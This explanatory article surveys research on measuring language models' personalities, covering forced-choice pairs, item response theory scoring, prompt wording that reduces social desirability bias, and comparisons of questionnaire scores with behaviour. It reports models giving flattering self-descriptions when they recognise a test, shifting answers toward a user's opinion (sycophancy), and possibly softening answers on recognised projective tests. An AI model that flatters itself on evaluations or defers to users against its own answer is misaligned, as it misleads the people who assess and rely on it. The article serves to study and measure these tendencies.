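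Next they dropped two statements about voting and used an optimisation program to choose 30 pairs from the remaining 98. The statements in a pair had to measure different traits and have ratings as close as possible, and every trait had to appear 12 times. Ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and 0.18 at most.

The table shows one of their pairs, and a bad pair made from two of their statements.

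| Pair | Left statement | Rating | Right statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Get chores done right away (conscientiousness) | 8.07 | Make friends easily (extraversion) | 8.07 |
| Badly matched | Get chores done right away (conscientiousness) | 8.07 | Am filled with doubts about things (neuroticism) | 2.72 |

Anyone trying to impress will pick the chores in the second pair, whatever they are really like themselves. In the first pair, they have to choose on some other basis, which the examiner hopes is the persona's character.

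The model then gives a graded preference from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate). A plain choice would record only which statement the model preferred. According to *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024), graded forced choice is about as valid as traditional forced choice and more reliable. The team randomised which statement appeared on the left, because a model that tends to answer 2 would otherwise favour the same traits every time.

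### Why counting the choices misleads

The simplest way to score such a test is to give a trait a point whenever its statement wins. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, illustrate the problem with this method using a block of four statements about relaxing easily, care over detail, working with others and high personal standards. The statement most like the test-taker earns 2 points, the one least like them earns 0, and the others earn 1 each, so the points in every block add up to exactly 4.

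If two models both fit "careful over detail" best and "working with others" least, they get identical scores, even if one fits all four statements very well and the other fits all four badly. Scores counted this way, which psychologists call ipsative, can show which of a model's traits is strongest, but not whether one model is more careful than another.

The fixed total also distorts the relationships between traits, because a point given to one trait can't go to another. With k traits of equal variance, the average correlation between them must be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for the Big Five, even if the traits actually rise and fall together.

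An earlier forced-choice study of models, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), has this problem. Six models ranked statements in blocks of three, and the top statement scored 1, the middle 0 and the bottom −1 (reversed for reverse-keyed statements). The statements were also matched less closely, since ratings within a block could differ by up to two points on a ten-point scale. Extraversion came out much lower than when the models rated statements, and Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that forced choice had removed some social pressure. But a chatbot could also rank statements about parties last because the others fit it better, and adding up the points would turn that into a low extraversion score.

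They also report that forced choice was more consistent than ratings for five of the six models, for instance 0.92 against 0.73 for GPT-4o. But the two scores come from different indices. The forced-choice index measures how often a model keeps the same order when the statements change places. It cannot fall below 0.5, and a model ranking at random would score about 0.66.

### Recovering the level of a trait

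Okada and colleagues scored their pairs with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's trait level from the pattern of answers and the properties of each statement. Their version assumes that every statement has a utility, meaning how well it fits the test-taker:

utility = a × θ

Here θ is the trait level, with 0 as the average, and a is how strongly the statement reflects the trait. For a reverse-keyed statement, a is negative. The preference between two statements depends on the difference:

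η = (utility of right − utility of left) / √2

The higher η is, the more likely the test-taker is to prefer the right-hand statement. Each pair of statements has its own cut-off points for turning η into an answer from 1 to 7.

Suppose a is 1.5 for the chores statement on the left and 0.5 for the friends statement on the right (invented values). A persona one unit above average on both traits has utilities of 1.5 and 0.5, so η = (0.5 − 1.5)/√2 = −0.71 and it leans towards the chores statement. A persona one unit below average on both has utilities of −1.5 and −0.5, so η = +0.71 and it leans towards the friends statement. Counting would miss that these two personas differ in level, because it treats the answers only as comparisons between traits. The model can use the answers to detect this difference because the chores statement is a stronger sign of its trait than the friends statement is.

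If both statements had the same strength, η would be 0 for both personas, and the pair could not be used to estimate their overall level. How well the method recovers absolute levels therefore depends on the statements. *It's All Relative* compared forced-choice tests with matching rating tests in 49 human samples and found that the dependence between forced-choice scores varied considerably.

### Results for nine models

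The nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 in three sizes each, tested in December 2025. Every persona answered the same 60 statements as ratings and as 30 pairs, under both instructions.

With ratings, the instruction to make a good impression made every model's profile more flattering on every trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The shifts shrank most for the models that had moved most with ratings, though some models still shifted noticeably with pairs.

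A shift can be fairly large here without being significant. With 50 personas and a correction for this many tests, d_z has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, and the researchers advise against using a format once the shift exceeds 0.5. The drop from 45 significant shifts to 4 is convincing evidence that pairs reduce faking, but it doesn't show that the other 41 shifts were zero.

A format could also resist faking because its scores no longer measure anything. Okada and colleagues checked for this by correlating the estimated profiles with the ones they had assigned. Ratings often matched the assigned profiles better than pairs did, though most correlations for pairs were above 0.5, the level they treat as acceptable. Pairs may have done worse partly because they yield 30 answers instead of 60. They recommend pairs when something gives the model a reason to flatter itself, and ratings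 otherwise.

Their list of pairs suggests another reason for the small shifts. The statements in a pair are equally desirable, so both describe the approved end of their traits or both describe the other end. An instruction that makes a persona kinder, calmer and more diligent therefore raises or lowers both utilities, and η changes only if one statement is stronger than the other. Matched pairs remove flattery because they hardly register an improvement in all traits at once, whether or not the improvement is real.

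This matters less for the personas than it might for chatbots answering as themselves, because the researchers sampled the personas' traits with the modest correlations found in people. In the study of 244 models by Zierahn's group, four of the five traits merged into a single approved profile. If chatbots do differ in how closely they fit that profile, matched pairs will make them look more alike than they are. Adding pairs that set a desirable statement against an undesirable one would give more information about the overall level, but those pairs would again have an obvious best answer. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* examines this choice for human tests and offers a seven-step procedure, with a tutorial for the free software package autoFC.

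### Faking on request and flattery without a request

A model whose scores shift a lot when it is told to impress has shown that it can follow the instruction. In Salecha and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's scores shifted without any such instruction, simply because it recognised the test. Instructed and spontaneous faking also differ in people. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, found larger effects in experiments than in real hiring, and suggest that faking is partly a laboratory phenomenon. This may be one reason why *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), which included real as well as simulated high-stakes testing, found an average inflation of only 0.06 for forced choice, compared with 0.41 in the comparisons of honest and faked responses.

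The design by Okada and colleagues has no condition without an instruction, so it can't measure how much a model flatters itself by default. Such a condition is easy to add. Suppose a model's neuroticism score is 3.0 when told to be honest, 2.4 with no instruction, and 2.0 when told to impress (invented numbers). The score with no instruction is 0.6 points below the honest score and 0.4 above the impress score, so in ordinary testing the model answers more as if it were trying to impress than as if it were trying to be honest. The 3.0 isn't necessarily the true score, since it only reflects how the model answers when told to be honest.

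The desirability ratings have weaknesses too, because the same kind of system supplied them. Okada and colleagues had the two rating models judge 100 trait adjectives that people had already rated, and the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. The 60 chosen statements have ratings with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so if the same correlation held for them, the models' ratings would typically differ from people's by about 2.9 × √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.9 points. The average gap within a pair is only 0.03 points in the models' ratings, so people may not find the paired statements as closely matched.

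Having models rate how flattering the statements sound may be the right approach for testing models, since a model can only flatter itself according to what it considers flattering. But of the nine models that took the test, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provided ratings. Four of the statements, including "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", got the top mark of 9 in all 60 ratings, so the ratings can't show whether one of them sounds better than another.

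The ratings also reflect what is desirable in an adult human. A chatbot answering as itself may strongly favor "Respect others" over "Remain calm under pressure", because its developer trained it to be respectful and calmness is hard to attribute to a chatbot. An examiner who wants a chatbot's default profile should collect new ratings of how desirable each statement is for an AI assistant, and build new pairs from them. Even then, the results with personas don't guarantee that the new pairs will work, because a chatbot answering as itself has no assigned profile to compare its scores with.

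Faking may be even harder to prevent on tests of unpleasant traits. *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* built matched forced-choice tests of traits such as those in the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), but people could still alter their scores when asked to.

### Cheaper changes to the prompt

Building matched pairs takes hundreds of ratings and a statistical model. Adding a line that asks the model to be honest is easier, and the best test of such shortcuts comes from political surveys. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) used three models to simulate the 5,441 respondents to a 2020 American election survey. Each simulated respondent had an age, race, party and other traits, and answered ten questions about topics such as refugees, gun control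 and health insurance.

For nine of the questions, the researchers decided which end of the answer options was socially desirable. They calculated a desirability gap, which is positive when the simulated answers lean further towards that end than the real ones. For example, if 60 per cent of real people and 80 per cent of simulated people chose the desirable option, the gap would be 0.20. At the start, the gap averaged 0.22 for the small Llama 3.1, 0.12 for the large one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini.

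The table shows how five changes to the prompt altered the size of the gap, ignoring its sign. Negative numbers mean the gap shrank, which is an improvement, and an asterisk marks effects whose 95 per cent interval across the questions excludes zero.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap before any change | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
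| Ask what "this respondent" would answer | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| The same, plus neutral wording for four questions | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Tell the model to value logic and evidence | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Ask for sincerity and promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |
| Reverse the question (six questions only) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |

The request for sincerity, which is standard in surveys of people on sensitive topics, widened GPT-4.1 mini's gap by a third. Telling a model that nobody will judge its answers may itself introduce the idea of judgement, though Chapala and colleagues did not test this explanation. An examiner should therefore test an honesty instruction on each model before adding it to a script.

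Asking in the third person works best, but it removes only about a fifth of the gap for the small Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, and it may make the large Llama slightly worse. Nine questions are also too few to say much about other surveys. When the researchers tried the full rewording on ten questions from another survey in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, only two questions clearly improved in all three countries on both the gap and the overall match with people's answers.

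Neutral wording added little reliable improvement beyond using the third person. Rewording the refugee question to ask about policy brought the large Llama's answers much closer to people's, which the third person alone had not done. For GPT-4.1 mini, rewording the income inequality question worsened the match with people's answers, which the third person alone had slightly improved. This fits the experiments on Big Five items, in which paraphrasing by hand did not remove the flattering shift.

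Reversing the question did worst on average, though reversing Big Five items had halved GPT-4's shift. Opinions are harder to reverse than self-descriptions. For example, the survey asked about an arrangement in which the man works and the woman looks after the home, and the reversed version asked about couples who share both roles. Someone can approve of sharing without disapproving of the traditional arrangement, so the two versions don't measure the same opinion, and all three models' answers moved much further from people's.

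A smaller gap doesn't always mean less flattery. On gay marriage, the large Llama chose "favor" less often than real respondents did, so there was no excess of socially desirable answers to remove, and the rewording moved the model's answers further from people's. On all nine questions, the socially desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a model with left-leaning opinions and no concern for approval would also show a positive gap. Chapala and colleagues say that their measure can't fully separate political leaning from approval-seeking.

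They offer three explanations for why using the third person helps. The model may be less likely to treat the question as a test of itself, it may have less reason to agree with the user when predicting somebody else's answer, or it may stop playing a character and start estimating what people like that character tend to say. All three would produce the same improvement, so we can't tell from the experiment which are correct.

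Which mechanism is at work matters when an examiner wants to use third-person wording elsewhere. When a model simulates human respondents, any of these mechanisms is acceptable, because the aim is to match real people's answers. When the examiner wants a chatbot's default profile, third-person wording may measure something else. A model could answer "How would this assistant rate 'I get nervous easily'?" by predicting from what it has read about chatbots. An examiner who uses this wording should also ask the same items in the first person and treat any difference as a finding to explain, since neither version comes with a correct answer.

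## Comparing test scores with behaviour

A score can pass all the earlier checks and still predict the model's behaviour poorly. Suppose a chatbot scores 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness with every examiner, wording, hint and answer scale. The examiner can conclude that it reliably describes itself as agreeable, but not that it gives way in an argument or stays polite to a rude user, because post-training could have taught it the description without the behaviour.

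A researcher who wants to know whether a model's test scores match its behaviour needs evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as choices the model makes in a task, text it writes for another purpose, or ratings by observers who have talked to it. Answering habits affect tasks too, though, and observers may rate the model too generously. Anthropic's comparison of self-reports with internal signals is also an outside check, but it doesn't show what the model will do.

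### Twelve models and five tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, then did five tasks adapted from psychology.

| Behaviour | What the model had to do |
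|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them |
| Social bias | Match words for two groups, such as typically White and Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad" |
| Knowing what it knows | Answer factual questions and state its confidence, which the team compared with its accuracy |
| Consistent confidence | Review each answer and state its confidence again |
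| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user has given the opposite opinion |

Research on people predicts the direction of most links between a trait and behaviour on a task. For example, agreeable people should conform more, and self-controlled people should take fewer risks. Only about 24 per cent of the links in the models were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the human direction, about the share expected by chance. GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68 per cent of links and the largest Qwen model in 82 per cent. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance, and one such result among 12 models could be luck.

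The team also told the models to be agreeable and tested how well each measure predicted which runs had this persona. When self-reported agreeableness rose by one standard deviation, the odds that the run had the persona rose by a factor of about 52 (regression coefficient 3.95, e^3.95 ≈ 52). For sycophancy the factor was e^0.03 ≈ 1.03, so how often a model gave in was almost no help in identifying the persona. Across three wordings of the persona, the sycophancy factor ranged from 0.95 to 1.4. A self-regulation persona likewise changed the models' questionnaire answers but not how they played the card game.

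The results for personas are more convincing than those for default behaviour, where each model had 27 runs, from three general system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats. The analysis therefore tested whether a model gave in more often under the settings in which it had rated itself slightly more agreeable. This could not show whether models that rate themselves as more agreeable give in more often than other models. Post-training had also made the models' Big Five answers about 40 per cent less variable, which left even less variation to analyse.

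### Assigned personalities

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. In every prompt, they told the model to answer as a person with a short biography, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. Combining 50 biographies with different instructions and answer formats produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

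The researchers set three conditions for a valid score. Scores on a 300-item inventory had to agree with scores for the same trait on a 44-item one. That agreement had to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. The scores also had to relate to 11 further tests, such as measures of linked traits, at least as strongly as people's scores do. Larger models with post-training came closest to meeting all three conditions. But the same simulated respondents also took the 11 further psychometric tests, so the third condition compares self-reports with other self-reports.

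In a separate step, the team described a personality in the prompt using 104 trait adjectives at nine levels of strength. The assigned personality then appeared in the model's social media posts. This is a comparison with behaviour outside the test, and it seems to contradict Han and colleagues.

Much of the difference probably comes from how far apart the scores were. Suppose behaviour rises by 0.5 points for every point of the trait, with random variation of 0.5 points around that line. If the trait scores have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

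r = 0.5s / √((0.5s)² + 0.5²)

If personas spread the scores so that s = 1, r is 0.71. If a model's default scores vary by only s = 0.1 between runs, r is 0.10. The relationship between trait and behaviour is the same in both cases, but the second study would probably not detect it.

The same prompt also influenced both the posts and the scores. A prompt that describes the character as very talkative raises its rating of "I am talkative" and makes its posts chattier. The examiner can predict both from the prompt, so the questionnaire shows only that the model followed it.

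Han and colleagues' personas did spread the scores, so neither point explains why they had so little effect on sycophancy. The kind of behaviour may matter more. The tone of a post is close to what the adjectives describe, while an agreeable character can be warm and still keep its opinion on a moral dilemma. Personas can also affect choices when the task is closer to the trait. In *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, Hedrih (2026) describes a study of three GPT models playing cooperation games. Agreeableness was the main trait promoting cooperation, and the other traits had limited effects.

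In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 for agreeableness without a persona. These scores are too close to explain any large difference in how much the models cooperate by default.

Direct comparisons of test scores with default behaviour have also found a poor match. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open models with profiles based on how likely each model was to express particular values or traits when answering real users' questions. The two sets of profiles differed substantially. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) found that using items written for models did not solve the problem.

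Serapio-García and colleagues give good support for using a questionnaire to check that a model has adopted a persona, at least when the persona is used for writing in character. Their method can't validate the score of a chatbot answering as itself, because the model was given a biography for every respondent it played.

### How readers see the same chatbots

A third kind of comparison uses observers. In November 2026, *Scientific Reports* published a study by Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, who tested 70 people and seven chatbots, including two versions of ChatGPT. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that the people and chatbots filled in questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism, then answered open questions in German such as "What are your hopes for the future?" Ten people and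 six chatbots read the answers, rated each writer's personality and guessed whether the writer was human.

The chatbots rated themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil*, human readers also rated the chatbots more favourably than they rated people on all five traits, with the largest gap for emotional stability.

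This agreement doesn't validate the self-ratings. The texts were self-descriptions, so a chatbot that presents itself well on a questionnaire could do the same in an essay about itself. A better comparison would use text written for another purpose, such as replies to an unreasonable customer. Readers also identified the writer correctly 83 per cent of the time, and someone who suspects the writer is a machine may rate it as calm for that reason alone.

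Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* reports that the chatbots' Big Five scores correlated at 0.88 with their scores a day later. It also reports that ratings of the human writers' texts correlated with the writers' questionnaire scores at 0.28 when people rated the texts and 0.33 when chatbots did. Nautilus says the readers identified traits in text written by AI, but the correlations of 0.28 and 0.33 are for human writers, so they aren't evidence that a chatbot's text matches its self-ratings.

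Seven chatbots would be too few to establish that anyway, because a correlation across seven points has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The comparison of formats is more useful. The chatbots differed from each other more clearly on the questionnaires than in the ratings of their texts. One possible reason is response bias, which has no equivalent in an essay.

### Picture stories

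Psychologists have also tried to avoid self-presentation by hiding what a test measures. In the Thematic Apperception Test, which dates from the 1930s, people look at ambiguous pictures and make up a story about each one. In theory, they project their own wishes and conflicts onto the characters, which is why tests of this kind are called projective. Critics have long complained that clinicians score them in different ways.

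In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave seven of the test's pictures to 15 models that can process images. Each model wrote 63 stories, three for each combination of picture and instruction wording, each in a new conversation. Four models then scored the stories from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions of how the characters understand themselves and others.

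The models averaged 6.2 to 6.4 for explaining why people act as they do, the complexity of their characters and a coherent sense of self. They scored lowest, between 4.9 and 5.5, on handling aggression, self-esteem and moral commitment. The abstract's claim that the models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression" is too strong, because these averages are well above the midpoint of 4.

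Newer and larger models generally scored higher, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 6.7. The higher scores may reflect writing ability more than personality. Dzega and colleagues note that the dimensions on which the models did best are related to intelligence in people. A model that writes richer stories will create more complex characters, whatever its own tendencies.

The scoring has problems too. Dzega and colleagues call the scorers' agreement with human experts excellent, but the rank correlations were 0.60 to 0.68, which leaves room for considerable disagreement. All four scorers came from the GPT and Claude families and were also among the 15 test-takers, so GPT-5 helped to score its own stories. Self-preference isn't obvious in the results, because two other scorers, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got only middling scores, but excluding each scorer from marking its own family would settle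 the question.

It is unclear whether the models recognised the test. Dzega and colleagues suspect that the models did and toned down hostile content as a result, but acknowledge that a limited ability to portray conflict could equally explain the low scores. Their experiment had no condition to distinguish these explanations. There is good reason to expect recognition, because the pictures are famous and psychology textbooks describe the standard request for a story with a beginning, a middle and an end. Post-training that discourages violent content could also produce tame stories without any recognition.

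An examiner could test whether recognising the pictures affected the model's aggression scores by using new pictures of similar scenes. If the scores rise, recognition probably mattered. She can also show the original pictures but replace the usual instructions with a request for a short magazine story, then ask the model what the task was for. Recognising a projective test may distort scores less than recognising the GAD-7, because the flattering answer is harder to work out. A high score for handling aggression still needs checking against how the model deals with an angry user.

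### Choosing the comparison first

An examiner who sees the scores before choosing a task can find some behaviour that fits them. She should therefore write down the comparison before seeing the scores, beginning with the claim that the score is meant to support. "This model is agreeable" is too vague to test, but "models with higher agreeableness scores change their answers more often when a user disagrees" is testable because it specifies a behaviour and a direction.

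The test setting should match what the score is for. For default behaviour, the task should contain no persona and no trait words. For a persona, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, suggest a useful "round trip" format in which a model with an assigned personality profile writes a life story and the story is evaluated against the profile. Ratings by observers suit traits that show up in conversation. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi have models play a family member, friend or coworker, talk to the model being tested and then rate its Big Five traits. These observers may share the tested model's habits, so some human ratings are worth collecting too.

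Comparing a test score with behaviour in one setting is rarely enough. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* cites work in which models seemed to have one personality when writing original posts and another when replying, while people stayed consistent. An examiner who compares a score only with replies may get a different result from one who uses only original posts.

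The researcher also needs to know that the task can detect a difference. For the sycophancy task, she can tell a model to defer to the user. If it still doesn't change its answers more often, the task is insensitive, and failing to find a link with agreeableness isn't evidence that there is none. Finally, she runs the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, fixes the number of models or personas, and has someone who hasn't seen the questionnaire scores mark the task.

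### Working out and reading a correlation

Suppose the examiner tests eight models. The table gives invented figures for each model's agreeableness score and the percentage of moral dilemmas in which it changed its answer to match the user's. The averages are 4.0 and 30 per cent. The last column gives the product of each model's differences from the two averages.

| Model | Agreeableness | Changed its answer | Product of distances |
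|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 30% | −0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| B | 3.8 | 22% | −0.2 × −8 = 1.6 |
| C | 3.9 | 36% | −0.1 × 6 = −0.6 |
| D | 4.0 | 20% | 0 × −10 = 0 |
| E | 4.0 | 38% | 0 × 8 = 0 |
| F | 4.1 | 28% | 0.1 × −2 = −0.2 |
| G | 4.2 | 26% | 0.2 × −4 = −0.8 |
| H | 4.4 | 40% | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 |

The products add up to 4.0. The squared distances add up to 0.42 for agreeableness and 384 for the changed answers, so

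r = 4.0 / √(0.42 × 384) = 0.31

Although that looks weak, it is similar to what psychologists find in people, so it would be unreasonable to expect a value of 0.9 from a chatbot. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, people's own personality scores correlated at 0.30 on average with ratings by their Facebook friends. For psychiatric symptoms, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports agreement of 0.43 to 0.45 between people and those who know them.

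Eight models are too few to establish a correlation of 0.31. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.50 to 0.83, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or negative. The result depends on Model H, and without it the correlation is −0.07. More runs of the same eight models would hardly narrow the interval. The examiner would need about 85 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. She could easily create 85 personas instead, but the result would then apply to personas rather than models.

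Noise in the measurements also lowers a correlation. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.88 and the task only 0.40, even a perfect relationship would give an average correlation of √(0.88 × 0.40) = 0.59. Dividing the observed 0.31 by 0.59 gives an estimate of 0.53 for the correlation without noise. This correction widens the interval by the same factor, so it doesn't make up for a small study. The task's low reliability is still a reason to lengthen it before concluding that the model's self-description is wrong.

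A larger study can support a negative conclusion. With 85 models and a correlation of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval is −0.16 to 0.26, which excludes the 0.30 correlation found between people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings of them. If the scores and the task were both reliable and the models differed enough on both, the examiner can report that agreeableness scores predict this behaviour less well than people's self-ratings predict their friends' ratings. Anyone choosing a chatbot that has to stand up to its users would then do better to rely on the sycophancy task and ignore the agreeableness score.
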